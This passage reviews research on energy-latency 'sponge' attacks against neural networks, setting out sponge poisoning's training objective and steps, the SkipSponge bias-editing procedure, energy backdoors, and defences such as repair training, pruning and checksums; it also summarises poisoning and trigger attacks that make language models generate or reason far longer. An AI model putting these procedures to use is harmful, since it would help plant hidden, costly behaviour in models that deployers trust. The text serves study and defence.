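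If the operator of ResNet-18 rejected every image with a density above 0.680, the average for the 100 densest photographs, this would stop most uniformly sampled images, which average 0.710. Many of the L-BFGS images, which average 0.672, would still get through, and the attacker could also send photographs with densities just below the limit. The largest increase in density the attacker could achieve would fall by about a quarter, from 0.118 to 0.088. On DenseNet-201, the same rule would cut the largest increase by more than half, from 0.078 to 0.035.

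The limit would reject fewer than 1 in 500 of ImageNet's photographs, but ImageNet is a poor guide to what a working camera records. Most of its pictures show a recognisable object, whereas a security camera may face a blank wall all night and a drone may film nothing but sky or water. The limit would then produce long runs of false alarms. Averaging the density over many images wouldn't solve this, because an attack on the battery would also look like a long run of flat images.

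Rejecting a legitimate image probably does more harm than using an extra 3 or 4 per cent of energy, so it makes more sense for a monitor to alert an operator than to reject images. For a battery-powered device, it may be simpler to allow for the extra energy in the design.

A program could also check the pixels before running the network, using the same sliding window that Müller and Quiring used. If the whole image is nearly one colour, there is nothing to classify, and the program can skip the network. This would stop uniform sampling and save energy on blank frames, but it wouldn't stop a photograph of a bird against a clear sky.

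Another option is to set small activations to zero. Krithivasan and colleagues initially set the cut-off to each layer's average activation on attack images, then adjusted it until sparsity rose with a tolerable loss of accuracy. This did little against their optimised images. It might work better against flat images, because their activations within a channel are nearly identical. In the example with a threshold of −0.3, if batch normalisation only shifts the outputs by 0.3, a flat image's activations all lie close to 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 would remove nearly all of them, but also about a third of the detailed image's non-zero activations, which would probably reduce accuracy.

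### Using the finding to save energy

The same mechanism could be used to make a network more efficient for users whose pictures are usually flat, such as photographs of marine life under water or objects against the sky. Müller and Quiring fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18 on 2,510 flat photographs from ImageNet. This raised activation sparsity on 216 other flat photographs by an average of 4.5 per cent. The negative thresholds also moved slightly upwards, as the explanation predicts. Fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen photographs did not increase sparsity, so the gain came from the flat images and not from the extra training.

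This was a small experiment on one network, with no reported figures for accuracy or energy use. Higher thresholds should also make the network less vulnerable to flat sponge images, but the attacks were not run on the retrained model.

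## Sponge poisoning: a model trained to use more energy on every input

An attacker who can only send pictures to a finished image classifier can raise its energy use by a few per cent, and only while sending them. Sponge poisoning alters the classifier's training so that more of its units stay active on ordinary inputs. Cinà and colleagues tested this on two networks and three collections of images. In simulation, the poisoned models used 12 to 57 per cent more energy than normally trained ones, while their accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points and sometimes rose. The team first posted the work in 2022, and the journal Information Sciences published it in 2025.

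### What the attacker controls

The main scenario is outsourced training. A customer who lacks the computing power to train a network sends a company the training images, a description of the network and a minimum accuracy. The company returns a trained model, and the customer tests it on images the company has not seen and uses it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest company, or someone who intercepts the exchange, can meet the accuracy requirement and still return a model with very few zeros.

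The other scenario is federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a server that combines them. A dishonest participant controls only some of the updates. To represent this weaker position, Cinà and colleagues altered the training step for only 5 or 15 per cent of the training images.

In both scenarios the attacker changes how the model learns from an image but leaves the images and their labels unchanged. Sponge poisoning therefore does not add bad examples to the training data, although other papers often describe it that way. If an attacker gave the selected images to an honest trainer, the attack would fail because they are ordinary training images.

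The confusion may come from an early abstract, in which Cinà and colleagues described an attacker who controls a few poisoning samples. In the later version, the attacker controls a few model updates. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried the attack on phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023). They write in their abstract that it involves "feeding the model with poisoned examples", but their algorithm adds an extra term to the gradient update, exactly as the original does. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found the attacker's privileges ambiguous and classified the attack under "full control" of training.

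The evidence for the federated scenario is also indirect. The published algorithm trains one set of weights in a single run, with no server that averages updates from honest participants or rejects unusual ones. The experiments used batches of 512 images. If 5 per cent of the images were selected and spread evenly, each batch would contain about 26 of them, so the attacker would influence nearly every update a little. This differs from a participant fully controlling one update in twenty.

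### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights w that minimise a loss L, which is large when the network gives wrong answers. Sponge poisoning subtracts a second term:

minimise Σ L(x, y, w) − λ × Σ E(x, w)

The first sum runs over all training images x with their labels y, and the second runs only over the set P of selected images. E stands for energy, but it is an approximate count of the non-zero activations that an image produces in the whole network. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the error while raising this count. λ sets how much the count matters. The team also divided E by the network's number of parameters, so that one value of λ has a similar meaning for small and large networks.

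The training run then goes as follows:

1. Start from random weights.
2. For each training image, calculate the gradient of L, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error.
3. If the image is in P, calculate the gradient of E as well, and update the weights with w ← w − α(∇L − λ∇E), where α is the step size.
4. If the image is not in P, make the ordinary update w ← w − α∇L.
5. Repeat for the chosen number of passes through the data (epochs), and hand over the final weights.

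Each image in P needs two forward and backward passes through the network instead of one, so with 5 per cent of the images in P, the attack adds only about 5 per cent to the computation needed for training.

### Why larger activations are the wrong goal

Cinà and colleagues first tried the objective that Shumailov and colleagues had used for sponge images, the ℓ2 norm of the activations, but it failed. The table shows the ratio of the poisoned model's energy use to a clean model's, and the accuracy of both.

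| Images | Network | Energy increase, 5% of images | Energy increase, 15% of images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 5% | Accuracy, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet-18 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | 0.961 | 0.951 | 0.880 | 0.891 | 0.892 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 1.003 | 1.002 | 0.947 | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
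| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.898 | 1.009 | 0.762 | 0.478 | 0.761 |
| CelebA | VGG16 | 0.754 | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.189 | 0.269 |

Nine of the twelve poisoned models used less energy than the clean ones, and the other three used at most 0.9 per cent more. On CelebA, with eight possible classes, VGG16's accuracy fell to 19 per cent.

Cinà and colleagues give two reasons. The norm rewards large activations rather than numerous ones, so training can raise it by scaling up a filter's weights. Scaling makes the filter's positive outputs larger and its negative outputs more negative, but ReLU still sets the same outputs to zero.

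The norm also works against weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps shrinking the weights to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data. The norm pushes the network towards larger activations, which generally need larger weights. The team blames overfitting for the lost accuracy.

### Counting active units

The quantity that matters to a zero-skipping chip is the number of non-zero activations, known as the ℓ0 norm. Like the search for sponge images, training needs a smoother score, so Cinà and colleagues replaced the count with an approximation. Each activation φ contributes

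φ² / (φ² + σ)

to the count, where σ is a small positive number. E is the sum of these contributions over all units in all layers.

With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.99, to the sum, one of 0.001 contributes about 0.01, and an exact zero contributes 0. Four activations of 5, 0, 0 and 0 therefore add up to about 1, while four of 0.1 add up to about 3.96. Because an activation of 0.1 already contributes almost the maximum of 1, increasing it further adds very little, so the weights can stay small and weight decay no longer interferes. The tanh function in Krithivasan and colleagues' image attack serves the same purpose.

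The choice of σ decides which activations the training pushes hardest.

| Activation | Count at σ = 0.1 | Count at σ = 0.0001 | Count at σ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At σ = 0.1, a unit's activation has to reach about 1 before it counts, so the term again rewards large activations. At σ = 10⁻¹⁰, even a very small activation counts in full. The term then closely approximates the true count, but like that count, it is flat nearly everywhere, so it guides training poorly. The team tried values from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ and found that energy use was highest at intermediate values. They chose 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR10 and GTSRB, and 10⁻⁶ for CelebA.

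The approximation does not act on silent units directly either. Its slope is

2σφ / (φ² + σ)²

which is zero when φ is zero. At σ = 0.0001 the slope peaks at about 65, for activations near 0.006, and has fallen to 0.2 by the time an activation reaches 0.1. The training therefore concentrates on units that are barely active.

Silent units probably become active because they share weights with units whose outputs are already weakly positive. All the outputs of one convolutional filter use the same weights and constant shift. An update that raises the filter's weakest positive outputs tends to raise the shift, which also raises outputs that were just below zero. Some of those become positive and are raised by later updates in the same way. Over thousands of updates, most of the channel can rise above zero.

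Many of the new activations may be very small. At σ = 10⁻⁶, the CelebA setting, an activation of 0.01 receives 99 per cent of the credit. A chip that stores activations in 8 bits over a range from 0 to 6 has steps of about 0.024, so it would round 0.01 to zero. Cinà and colleagues did not test low-precision chips, where their strongest results might be weaker.

The other setting, λ, controls the trade-off between energy use and accuracy. The team tried values from 0.1 to 10. Higher values produced models that used more energy, but they made the error on held-out images unstable and eventually reduced accuracy. The team chose both settings using 100 held-out images. Repeating the comparison on the full test sets of more than 10,000 images gave nearly the same results, so an attacker needs very little data to tune the attack.

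### Results in the simulator

The two networks were ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, and VGG16, with about 138 million. The team trained both for 100 epochs on each of three collections:

- CIFAR10 has 60,000 tiny colour pictures in 10 classes.
- GTSRB consists of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes.
- CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The team sorted them into eight classes according to heavy make-up, a slightly open mouth and a smile.

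The energy figures come from the simulator that Shumailov and colleagues wrote. The table shows the stronger version of the attack, with λ between 2.5 and 10 and 15 per cent of the images in P. The ceiling is the largest possible increase, which is 1 divided by the clean energy ratio.

| Images | Network | Energy ratio, clean | Energy ratio, poisoned | Energy increase | Ceiling | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
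|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet-18 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 0.923 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 0.880 | 0.879 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 0.767 | 0.967 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 0.708 | 0.956 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.673 | 0.978 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 0.762 | 0.781 |
| CelebA | VGG16 | 0.627 | 0.984 | 1.57 | 1.59 | 0.771 | 0.797 |

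For VGG16 on CelebA, the attack removed 96 per cent of the saving from zero-skipping, and the poisoned model was more accurate than the clean one. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 it removed 69 per cent.

Cinà and colleagues conclude that large models such as VGG16 are especially vulnerable. But on each dataset, the attack removed almost the same share of the energy saving from both networks: 69 and 66 per cent on CIFAR10, 86 and 85 on GTSRB, and 93 and 96 on CelebA. This suggests that VGG16 shows the larger increase simply because its clean version has more zeros for the attack to remove.

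The difference between the datasets is harder to explain. The team suggests that the attack works better on larger images, since the CelebA images were 64 pixels wide and the others 32. But CelebA also has more than three times as many training images as CIFAR10, so the attack had many more training updates in which to take effect. Training for 100 epochs in batches of 512 takes about 32,000 updates on CelebA, compared with 10,000 on CIFAR10 and 8,000 on GTSRB.

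The share of images in P had little effect. Going from 5 to 15 per cent never changed the energy increase by more than 0.016, and with λ = 1 the larger share gave slightly lower energy use in five of the six cases. Raising λ had a much greater effect. For VGG16 on GTSRB, the increase went from 1.15 at λ = 1 to 1.35 at λ = 10. A likely reason is that the ordinary loss depends little on how many units are active, so the clean updates don't reduce the density and even small increases add up.

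Accuracy on CelebA rose by 2 to 3 percentage points in all eight runs. Cinà and colleagues conjecture that a network with many weakly active units reaches a smoother solution than one with a few strongly active units, and so memorises less. They report one figure for each setting and no variation across repeated runs, but a rise in all eight is unlikely to be due to chance.

As with sponge images, the increase in energy use depends on a chip that skips zeros, so a customer who runs the model on an ordinary GPU would see little or no increase. The paper's title mentions latency as well as energy, but the team reports no running times.

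### Which layers change

The increase comes from the layers that compute a maximum, ReLU and max pooling. Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window, so it returns zero only if every value in the window is zero or less. In some ReLU layers of the poisoned VGG16, every unit was active.

The convolutions themselves hardly changed, because their sums are almost never exactly zero even in a clean network.

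In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, sponge poisoning changed the early layers most. The first ReLU went from about 50 to 90 per cent active, while the last gained only about 10 percentage points. On CelebA, all the ReLU layers became fully active. Someone who controls training can alter every layer directly, whereas a sponge image has less effect on deeper layers.

### A much smaller effect in a later test

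For their 2025 survey, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues trained their own poisoned models and got a far weaker result than Cinà and colleagues. The energy ratio of their ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 rose by 0.6 per cent, from 0.866 to 0.871, compared with the 23 per cent increase Cinà's team reported for the same network and dataset. The survey team also ran tests with Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and MobileNet v2, an image classifier designed for phones.

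| Network | Images | Energy, clean (mJ) | Energy, poisoned (mJ) | Increase | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR10 | 50.57 | 50.88 | 0.6% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 50.86 | 51.30 | 0.9% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| MobileNet v2 | CIFAR10 | 82.23 | 83.03 | 1.0% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| MobileNet v2 | Tiny ImageNet | 82.34 | 84.29 | 2.4% | 72.7% | 70.9% |

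Part of the gap arises because the survey's clean ResNet-18 started with a ratio of 0.866, so its energy use could rise by at most 15 per cent, compared with 34 per cent in the original experiment. The clean model used about 51 millijoules per image, almost the same as ResNet-18 on full-size ImageNet photographs in the 2020 study, so the survey team probably enlarged the small pictures before training.

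The ceiling can't account for all of it, though. The survey's attack removed only 4 per cent of the available saving from ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, while Cinà and colleagues removed 69 per cent. A weak λ, a badly chosen σ or a short training run from an already trained network could produce such a low result, but the comparison lists no values for λ or σ. The attack evidently needs tuning for each network and dataset, and 1.57 is the best result of a careful search, so an attacker shouldn't expect to match it at the first attempt.

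### Repairing a poisoned model

The customer can undo the damage with the same objective by changing the minus sign before λ to a plus, so that training lowers both the error and the number of active units. Cinà and colleagues trained each of the six poisoned models from the stronger attack in this way for another 100 epochs, with 5 per cent of the images in P.

| Images | Network | λ in the attack | λ in the repair | Ratio, clean | Ratio, poisoned | Ratio, repaired | Accuracy, poisoned | Accuracy, repaired |
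|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet-18 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.909 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 0.879 | 0.855 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 5 | 1 | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 0.927 |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 10 | 1 | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.932 | 0.903 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 | 0.781 | 0.780 |
| CelebA | VGG16 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 | 0.797 | 0.787 |

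On CelebA, the repair more than reversed the attack. ResNet-18 ended at a ratio of 0.564, using 16 per cent less energy than the clean model, and was slightly more accurate. On CIFAR10, the repaired models came within 4 per cent of the clean models' energy use. The repair worked least well on GTSRB, where it removed about half of ResNet-18's increase in energy use and less than a fifth of VGG16's.

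Stronger repairs worked better. The model recovered completely where λ was as large in the repair as in the attack, but hardly at all where it was a tenth as large. The team chose the repair settings to protect accuracy, since a strong push towards zeros can permanently switch units off, so a larger λ might not have been an option for GTSRB.

In their conclusion, Cinà and colleagues call the attack irreversible unless the victim completely retrains the model. Their results support a narrower claim, that repairing the model takes as long as training one from scratch. Models repaired for fewer epochs still used more energy than a clean model or were less accurate. They argue that a customer who outsourced the training because they lacked computing power couldn't carry out such a repair, and would do better to discard the model.

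The argument is strongest for very large models. A modern GPU can train ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 in well under an hour. Repair is also a one-time cost, while the model uses extra energy every time it runs. A manufacturer who installs one model on a million devices therefore has good reason to pay for the repair, though the customer has to notice the problem first.

Pruning would take much less computation than retraining. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) poisoned small networks that recognise human movement, then removed 10 to 50 per cent of their weights or units. They report that removing a tenth of the units clearly reduced energy use and running time while keeping accuracy similar. Gu and colleagues report that pruning reduced the overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times the normal energy use.

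This is weak evidence that pruning removes the poison. Energy also fell when Hasan and colleagues pruned clean models. They estimated energy in software on a desktop computer with a GPU, and some readings were practically zero, below what the tool could resolve. Standard routines on such a machine don't skip calculations with zeros, so a fourfold increase in energy is hard to attribute to having fewer zeros and may largely be measurement error.

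### Poisoning through data alone

An attacker who needed no access to the training process would be more worrying. Someone who publishes images on the web, for example, might get them into a dataset that an honest company later uses. Cinà and colleagues leave for future research the case where an attacker can supply a few training samples but can't change the learning algorithm. This question still seems to be open for activation density. The training-time attacks on activation sparsity in Gu and colleagues' 2026 survey work by altering updates, objectives or weights.

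The obstacle is that a training example consists of an image and a label, neither of which specifies how many units should be active. An honest trainer minimises only the error, so the attacker would have to find images for which the most accurate solution also activates many units.

Müller and Quiring fine-tuned a network on flat photographs and raised its activation sparsity on similar ones, which hints that training data can shift sparsity. The increase saved energy, but it was small even though every image in the fine-tuning set was flat. An attacker would need to lower sparsity using only a small fraction of the data.

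An attacker can poison a model through its training data alone when the examples themselves show the extra work. A language model, for instance, learns how long its answers should be from the example answers it is trained on. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a single poisoned example, costing less than a dollar, made a commercial model write until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens.

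The most reliable examples used the form "Repeat [repetition unit] [repetition number] times". After fine-tuning, the models still repeated the right word, but ignored the number and continued to the limit. Examples built on recursion, long articles and source code worked badly, leading to answers that averaged only about 400, 1,430 and 160 tokens respectively. Gu and colleagues report that a version with a trigger succeeded every time with less than 1 per cent of the data poisoned, and that the effect survived later safety training.

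Work from 2025 applies sponge poisoning to reasoning models. *BadThink* (2025) describes two ways to poison the worked examples used in training. The attacker can repeat the original reasoning over and over, or have another language model write a longer version that still reads naturally. The poisoned model reasons at normal length until a trigger appears in the prompt. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes a trigger whose strength the attacker can adjust to control how much longer the reasoning becomes. Since the final answers stay correct, the attack can't be detected by checking accuracy alone.

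These attacks add steps to the computation without reducing the number of zero activations, so they raise the victim's energy use on any hardware. They are similar to the sponge texts that lengthen a translation, and provide little evidence about whether poisoned data alone could make a classifier's zero activations nonzero.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe two intermediate cases in image classifiers. The first, a 2024 attack by Huang and co-authors, targets networks with early exits, which stop computing once an intermediate layer is confident of the answer. Although the paper has "data poisoning" in its title, the attack also changes the training objective to make the early exits less confident. The second, by Chen and Li in 2023, alters part of the training data by adding images that are hard to classify, so the network needs more epochs to reach the required accuracy. This makes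 training longer, but the finished model doesn't necessarily use more energy.

### Checking a model before deployment

Gu and colleagues point out that sponge poisoning leaves nothing unusual in the inputs, so a filter on incoming images can't detect it. In 2025, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues could name only one defence designed to stop energy attacks, and it cleans up camera images, so a customer has to examine the model itself.

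Anyone who has the model can run a few hundred ordinary images through it on any computer, count the zeros after each ReLU and estimate the energy ratio with a simulator. Unlike an attack that needs a trigger, sponge poisoning raises energy use on every image, so ordinary images are enough to reveal it.

Cinà and colleagues note that clean models differ widely and that the customer can't predict the right result without training the network. Their own clean models had ratios from 0.63 to 0.77, while those in the 2020 study ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. Even ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 had a ratio of 0.75 in one laboratory and 0.87 in another. With λ = 1, the poisoned models for CIFAR10 and GTSRB had ratios of 0.81 to 0.86, which would look normal.

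A customer could still set a generous limit and reject every model with a ratio above 0.9. They would then accept all the clean models in these three studies and reject 14 of the 24 that Cinà and colleagues poisoned with their approximate count. An attacker who knew the limit could lower λ to stay just under it. The increase would then be at most 20 per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, but 44 per cent for VGG16 on CelebA, because a network with many zeros starts further below the limit.

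Density in individual layers may be more revealing than the total. The convolutions are always active, so they dilute the overall ratio. A ReLU layer is meant to set negative inputs to zero, and one in which nearly every unit is active on nearly every image hardly does this. Nobody appears to have tested this as a detector, and an attacker could respond by spreading a smaller increase over more layers. The closest comparison would be with a second model of the same design, trained on the same images by someone else, but that doubles the training cost.

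The safest course for a battery-powered device is to plan for a model with no zeros. The designer of a product based on VGG16 and CelebA would then have to allow for 59 per cent more energy than an unpoisoned model needs, which removes most of the reason for buying a chip that skips zeros.

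## Changing a finished model, and raising energy only on a trigger

Sponge poisoning requires the attacker to control the training, and the poisoned model uses more energy on every input, so a customer can discover the attack with ordinary images. Two later attacks each avoid one of these weaknesses. SkipSponge edits a model that is already trained, and an energy backdoor raises energy use only when an input carries a trigger. In simulation, both usually had a much smaller effect on image classifiers than well-tuned sponge poisoning.

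### Raising a bias

Te Lintelo and colleagues first called their attack SpongeNet and renamed it SkipSponge before the final version of the paper appeared in September 2025. The attack changes only a network's biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums before the ReLU. In a network with batch normalisation, the bias is the β in the batch normalisation formula, and each channel has one.

Raising a channel's bias lifts all its outputs by the same amount. Suppose four outputs are −1.2, −0.6, −0.3 and 0.4. ReLU keeps only the last. If the attacker raises the bias by 0.5, the outputs become −0.7, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and ReLU keeps two. If a channel's outputs follow a normal distribution with a mean one standard deviation below zero, about 16 per cent of them are positive. Raising the bias by half a standard deviation makes about 31 per cent of them positive, and raising it by two makes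 about 84 per cent positive.

The change also raises outputs that were already positive. In the example, 0.4 becomes 0.9, so the next layer receives values it did not learn to handle. The attacker therefore needs channels that can shift without reducing the network's accuracy much.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the layers that produce zeros, which are mainly the ReLU layers.
2. Select the layers directly before them, and work from the start of the network to the end. Early layers usually have more activations, and a change to one layer alters everything after it.
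3. Run a small batch of images, at most 1 per cent of the dataset, through the clean model and record the outputs that each bias affects.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of those outputs, and start with the bias whose mean is most negative, because its channel produces many zeros.
5. Raise the bias by a fraction of the standard deviation, usually half, and test the model. Undo the change if energy use falls or if accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen limit. Otherwise raise the bias again, up to two standard deviations in total.

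The attacker needs the model's architecture and parameters, a way to estimate its energy use, and the small batch of images. For CIFAR10, 1 per cent of the training set is 500 images. The attack uses no gradients.

The attack can require many test runs. ResNet-18 has almost 4,000 biases that feed a ReLU, so trying four steps for each would take up to about 16,000 runs. With 500 images per run, that is roughly half the computation of training the network on CIFAR10 for 100 epochs. An attacker can avoid most of this computation by stopping early, since te Lintelo and colleagues found that nearly all the extra energy came from the first few layers. The first layer of ResNet-18 has only 64 biases. Changing them affects many activations, but it also tends to use up all the accuracy loss the attacker allows, leaving little room for changes in later layers.

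Te Lintelo and colleagues describe three possible attackers: a company that trains models for customers, someone who uploads a tampered model to a hosting service, and a malicious employee. The training company could use sponge poisoning instead, so SkipSponge's modest requirements matter mainly to the other two attackers.

### The effect on image classifiers

The team allowed accuracy to fall by 5 percentage points and compared SkipSponge with sponge poisoning. They ran sponge poisoning using Cinà and colleagues' published code. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The energy figures show the increase over a clean model and come from Shumailov and colleagues' simulator.

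| Network | Images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, SkipSponge | Energy, SkipSponge | Accuracy, sponge poisoning | Energy, sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | MNIST | 99% | 94% | +11.8% | 97% | +8.9% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 | 91% | 86% | +4.0% | 89% | +32.6% |
| VGG16 | GTSRB | 88% | 83% | +6.5% | 74% | +25.8% |
| VGG16 | Tiny ImageNet | 55% | 50% | +3.3% | 44% | +38.6% |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 99% | 94% | +6.7% | 98% | +6.4% |
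| ResNet-18 | CIFAR10 | 92% | 87% | +3.0% | 91% | +22.6% |
| ResNet-18 | GTSRB | 93% | 88% | +3.6% | 92% | +13.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 57% | 52% | +1.4% | 54% | +25.8% |

SkipSponge did best on the digits and worst on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A likely reason is that a network with an easy task can tolerate larger changes before its accuracy falls.

Te Lintelo and colleagues argue that SkipSponge is stealthier because it changes the network less. In VGG16 on CIFAR10, sponge poisoning raised the share of positive activations in every layer, by 10 to 50 per cent, and to more than 95 per cent in places. SkipSponge left some layers unchanged and raised others by only a few percentage points. They also argue that a small, lasting increase in energy use can do more damage than a large one the victim soon notices. On VGG16 and CIFAR10, though, SkipSponge would have to go unnoticed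 for about eight times as long as sponge poisoning to waste the same amount of energy.

SkipSponge's accuracy losses weaken the claim that it is stealthy. It lowered accuracy by the full 5 points allowed on every classifier, while sponge poisoning lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Customers routinely test accuracy and rarely count zeros, so many would notice a 5-point loss before a 3 per cent rise in energy use. The attacker can set a lower limit on accuracy loss, and the team also tried 0, 1 and 2 per cent, but lower limits produce smaller energy increases.

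In the same comparison, te Lintelo and colleagues found that sponge poisoning raised the energy use of ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 by 22.6 per cent, close to the 23 per cent originally reported. The 0.6 per cent increase in the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues therefore probably reflects that team's settings rather than an error in the original experiment.

Like the other attacks that reduce the number of zeros, SkipSponge depends on ReLU. When te Lintelo and colleagues replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, the potential energy increase was insignificant.

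### Models that produce images

Te Lintelo and colleagues also attacked two generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. They used StarGAN to edit photographs of faces, changing the person's apparent age or turning their hair black, and CGAN to generate handwritten digits from random noise. They also attacked two kinds of autoencoder, which compress an image and then reconstruct it.

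These models have no classification accuracy, so the team compared their output with a clean model's using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They stopped SkipSponge when SSIM fell to 0.95, which happened on every model.

| Model | Task or images | Energy, SkipSponge | Energy, sponge poisoning | SSIM, sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | Change of age | +4.8% | +1.5% | 0.84 |
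| StarGAN | Black hair | +5.3% | +1.4% | 0.84 |
| CGAN | MNIST | +4.9% | +0.1% | 0.49 |
| Autoencoder | MNIST | +13.1% | +4.4% | 0.93 |
| Autoencoder | CIFAR10 | +9.6% | +7.1% | 0.88 |
| Variational autoencoder | MNIST | +9.3% | +3.6% | 0.96 |
| Variational autoencoder | CIFAR10 | +8.7% | +2.7% | 0.93 |

SkipSponge raised energy use more than sponge poisoning did on all of these models. The largest increase in the paper was 13.1 per cent, on an autoencoder, and no classifier's energy use rose by more than 11.8 per cent.

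SkipSponge gets better similarity scores because it edits the clean model itself, which keeps its output close to the original. The advantage has little to do with stealth, since sponge poisoning trains a new model from scratch, and even two GANs trained without an attack can generate different digits from the same noise. Te Lintelo and colleagues acknowledge that the sponge-poisoned models produce realistic images that merely look different.

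The same problem affects their user study. They showed people 20 sets of faces, each with one image from the clean StarGAN and one from each attacked version, and asked which attacked version was closer to the clean one. Forty-seven people took part without any background information and chose SkipSponge in 87.02 per cent of their answers. Another 16, who all had a background in computer science and knew about sponge attacks, were told what to look for and chose it in 87.19 per cent.

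The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so knowing about the attacks seems not to have mattered. But a real customer has no clean version for comparison, so a better test of stealth would show people one image at a time and ask whether anything looked wrong.

### Defences aimed at weights and at biases

Te Lintelo and colleagues tried three ways to repair an attacked model without fully retraining it. One adds random noise to the parameters, and another clips the largest values. They increased the noise or clipping until accuracy fell by 5 per cent. The third, fine-pruning, sets some parameters to zero and then retrains the model for 5 per cent of the original number of epochs.

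Defenders usually apply such methods to the weights of convolutional layers. Noise and clipping had almost no effect there because they left the raised biases in place. Random noise can also turn some negative sums positive. The team then adapted all three methods to the biases in batch normalisation, adding only negative noise, lowering only the highest biases and pruning only positive ones. The table gives the percentage increase in energy over a clean model for some of the models.

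| Model | Attack | No defence | Noise on weights | Negative noise on biases | Clipped biases | Fine-pruned biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | SkipSponge | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | SkipSponge | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| VGG16, MNIST | SkipSponge | 11.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| StarGAN, change of age | SkipSponge | 4.8 | 5.1 | 2.1 | −2.2 | 1.3 |
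| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | Sponge poisoning | 22.6 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | Sponge poisoning | 32.6 | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 31.6 |

The adapted defences removed most of SkipSponge's effect on the CIFAR10 classifiers but little of it on VGG16 trained on MNIST, where the attack had been strongest. They barely affected the sponge-poisoned classifiers, except VGG16 on MNIST. Correcting the biases is not enough to undo sponge poisoning, which also changes the weights.

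Defending with noise or clipping lowers accuracy by another 5 per cent on a model that has already lost 5 points. Lowering biases creates zeros in any ReLU network, so a defended model can use less energy than the clean one, which explains the negative figures in the table.

Fine-pruning, by contrast, raised the accuracy of all eight classifiers that SkipSponge had altered, by 2 to 5 points, presumably because of the retraining. But it did not always lower their energy use. ResNet-18 on GTSRB returned to its original 93 per cent accuracy while its energy increase rose from 3.6 to 3.8 per cent. A customer who retrains a tampered model to improve its accuracy could thus remove the most visible sign of the attack without removing the extra energy use. An attacker with enough data might do the same before handing the model over, though te Lintelo and colleagues did not test this.

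Fine-pruning reduced StarGAN's SSIM from 0.95 to between 0.80 and 0.84. At 0.80 and below, the faces were visibly blurred and their backgrounds oversaturated.

If the original model is available, a customer can use a simpler check and compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with one that the developer has published. Altering even one bias changes the checksum. The check also guards against attacks that change much less of a model. For example, the attack in *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes language models generate text endlessly by flipping one to four bits in their weights. The check offers no protection if the developer is the attacker.

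### An energy backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to activation sparsity. The attacker adds a ramp, a gradual change in brightness across the picture, to fewer than 5 per cent of the training images as the trigger. As with sponge poisoning, the attacker controls the training.

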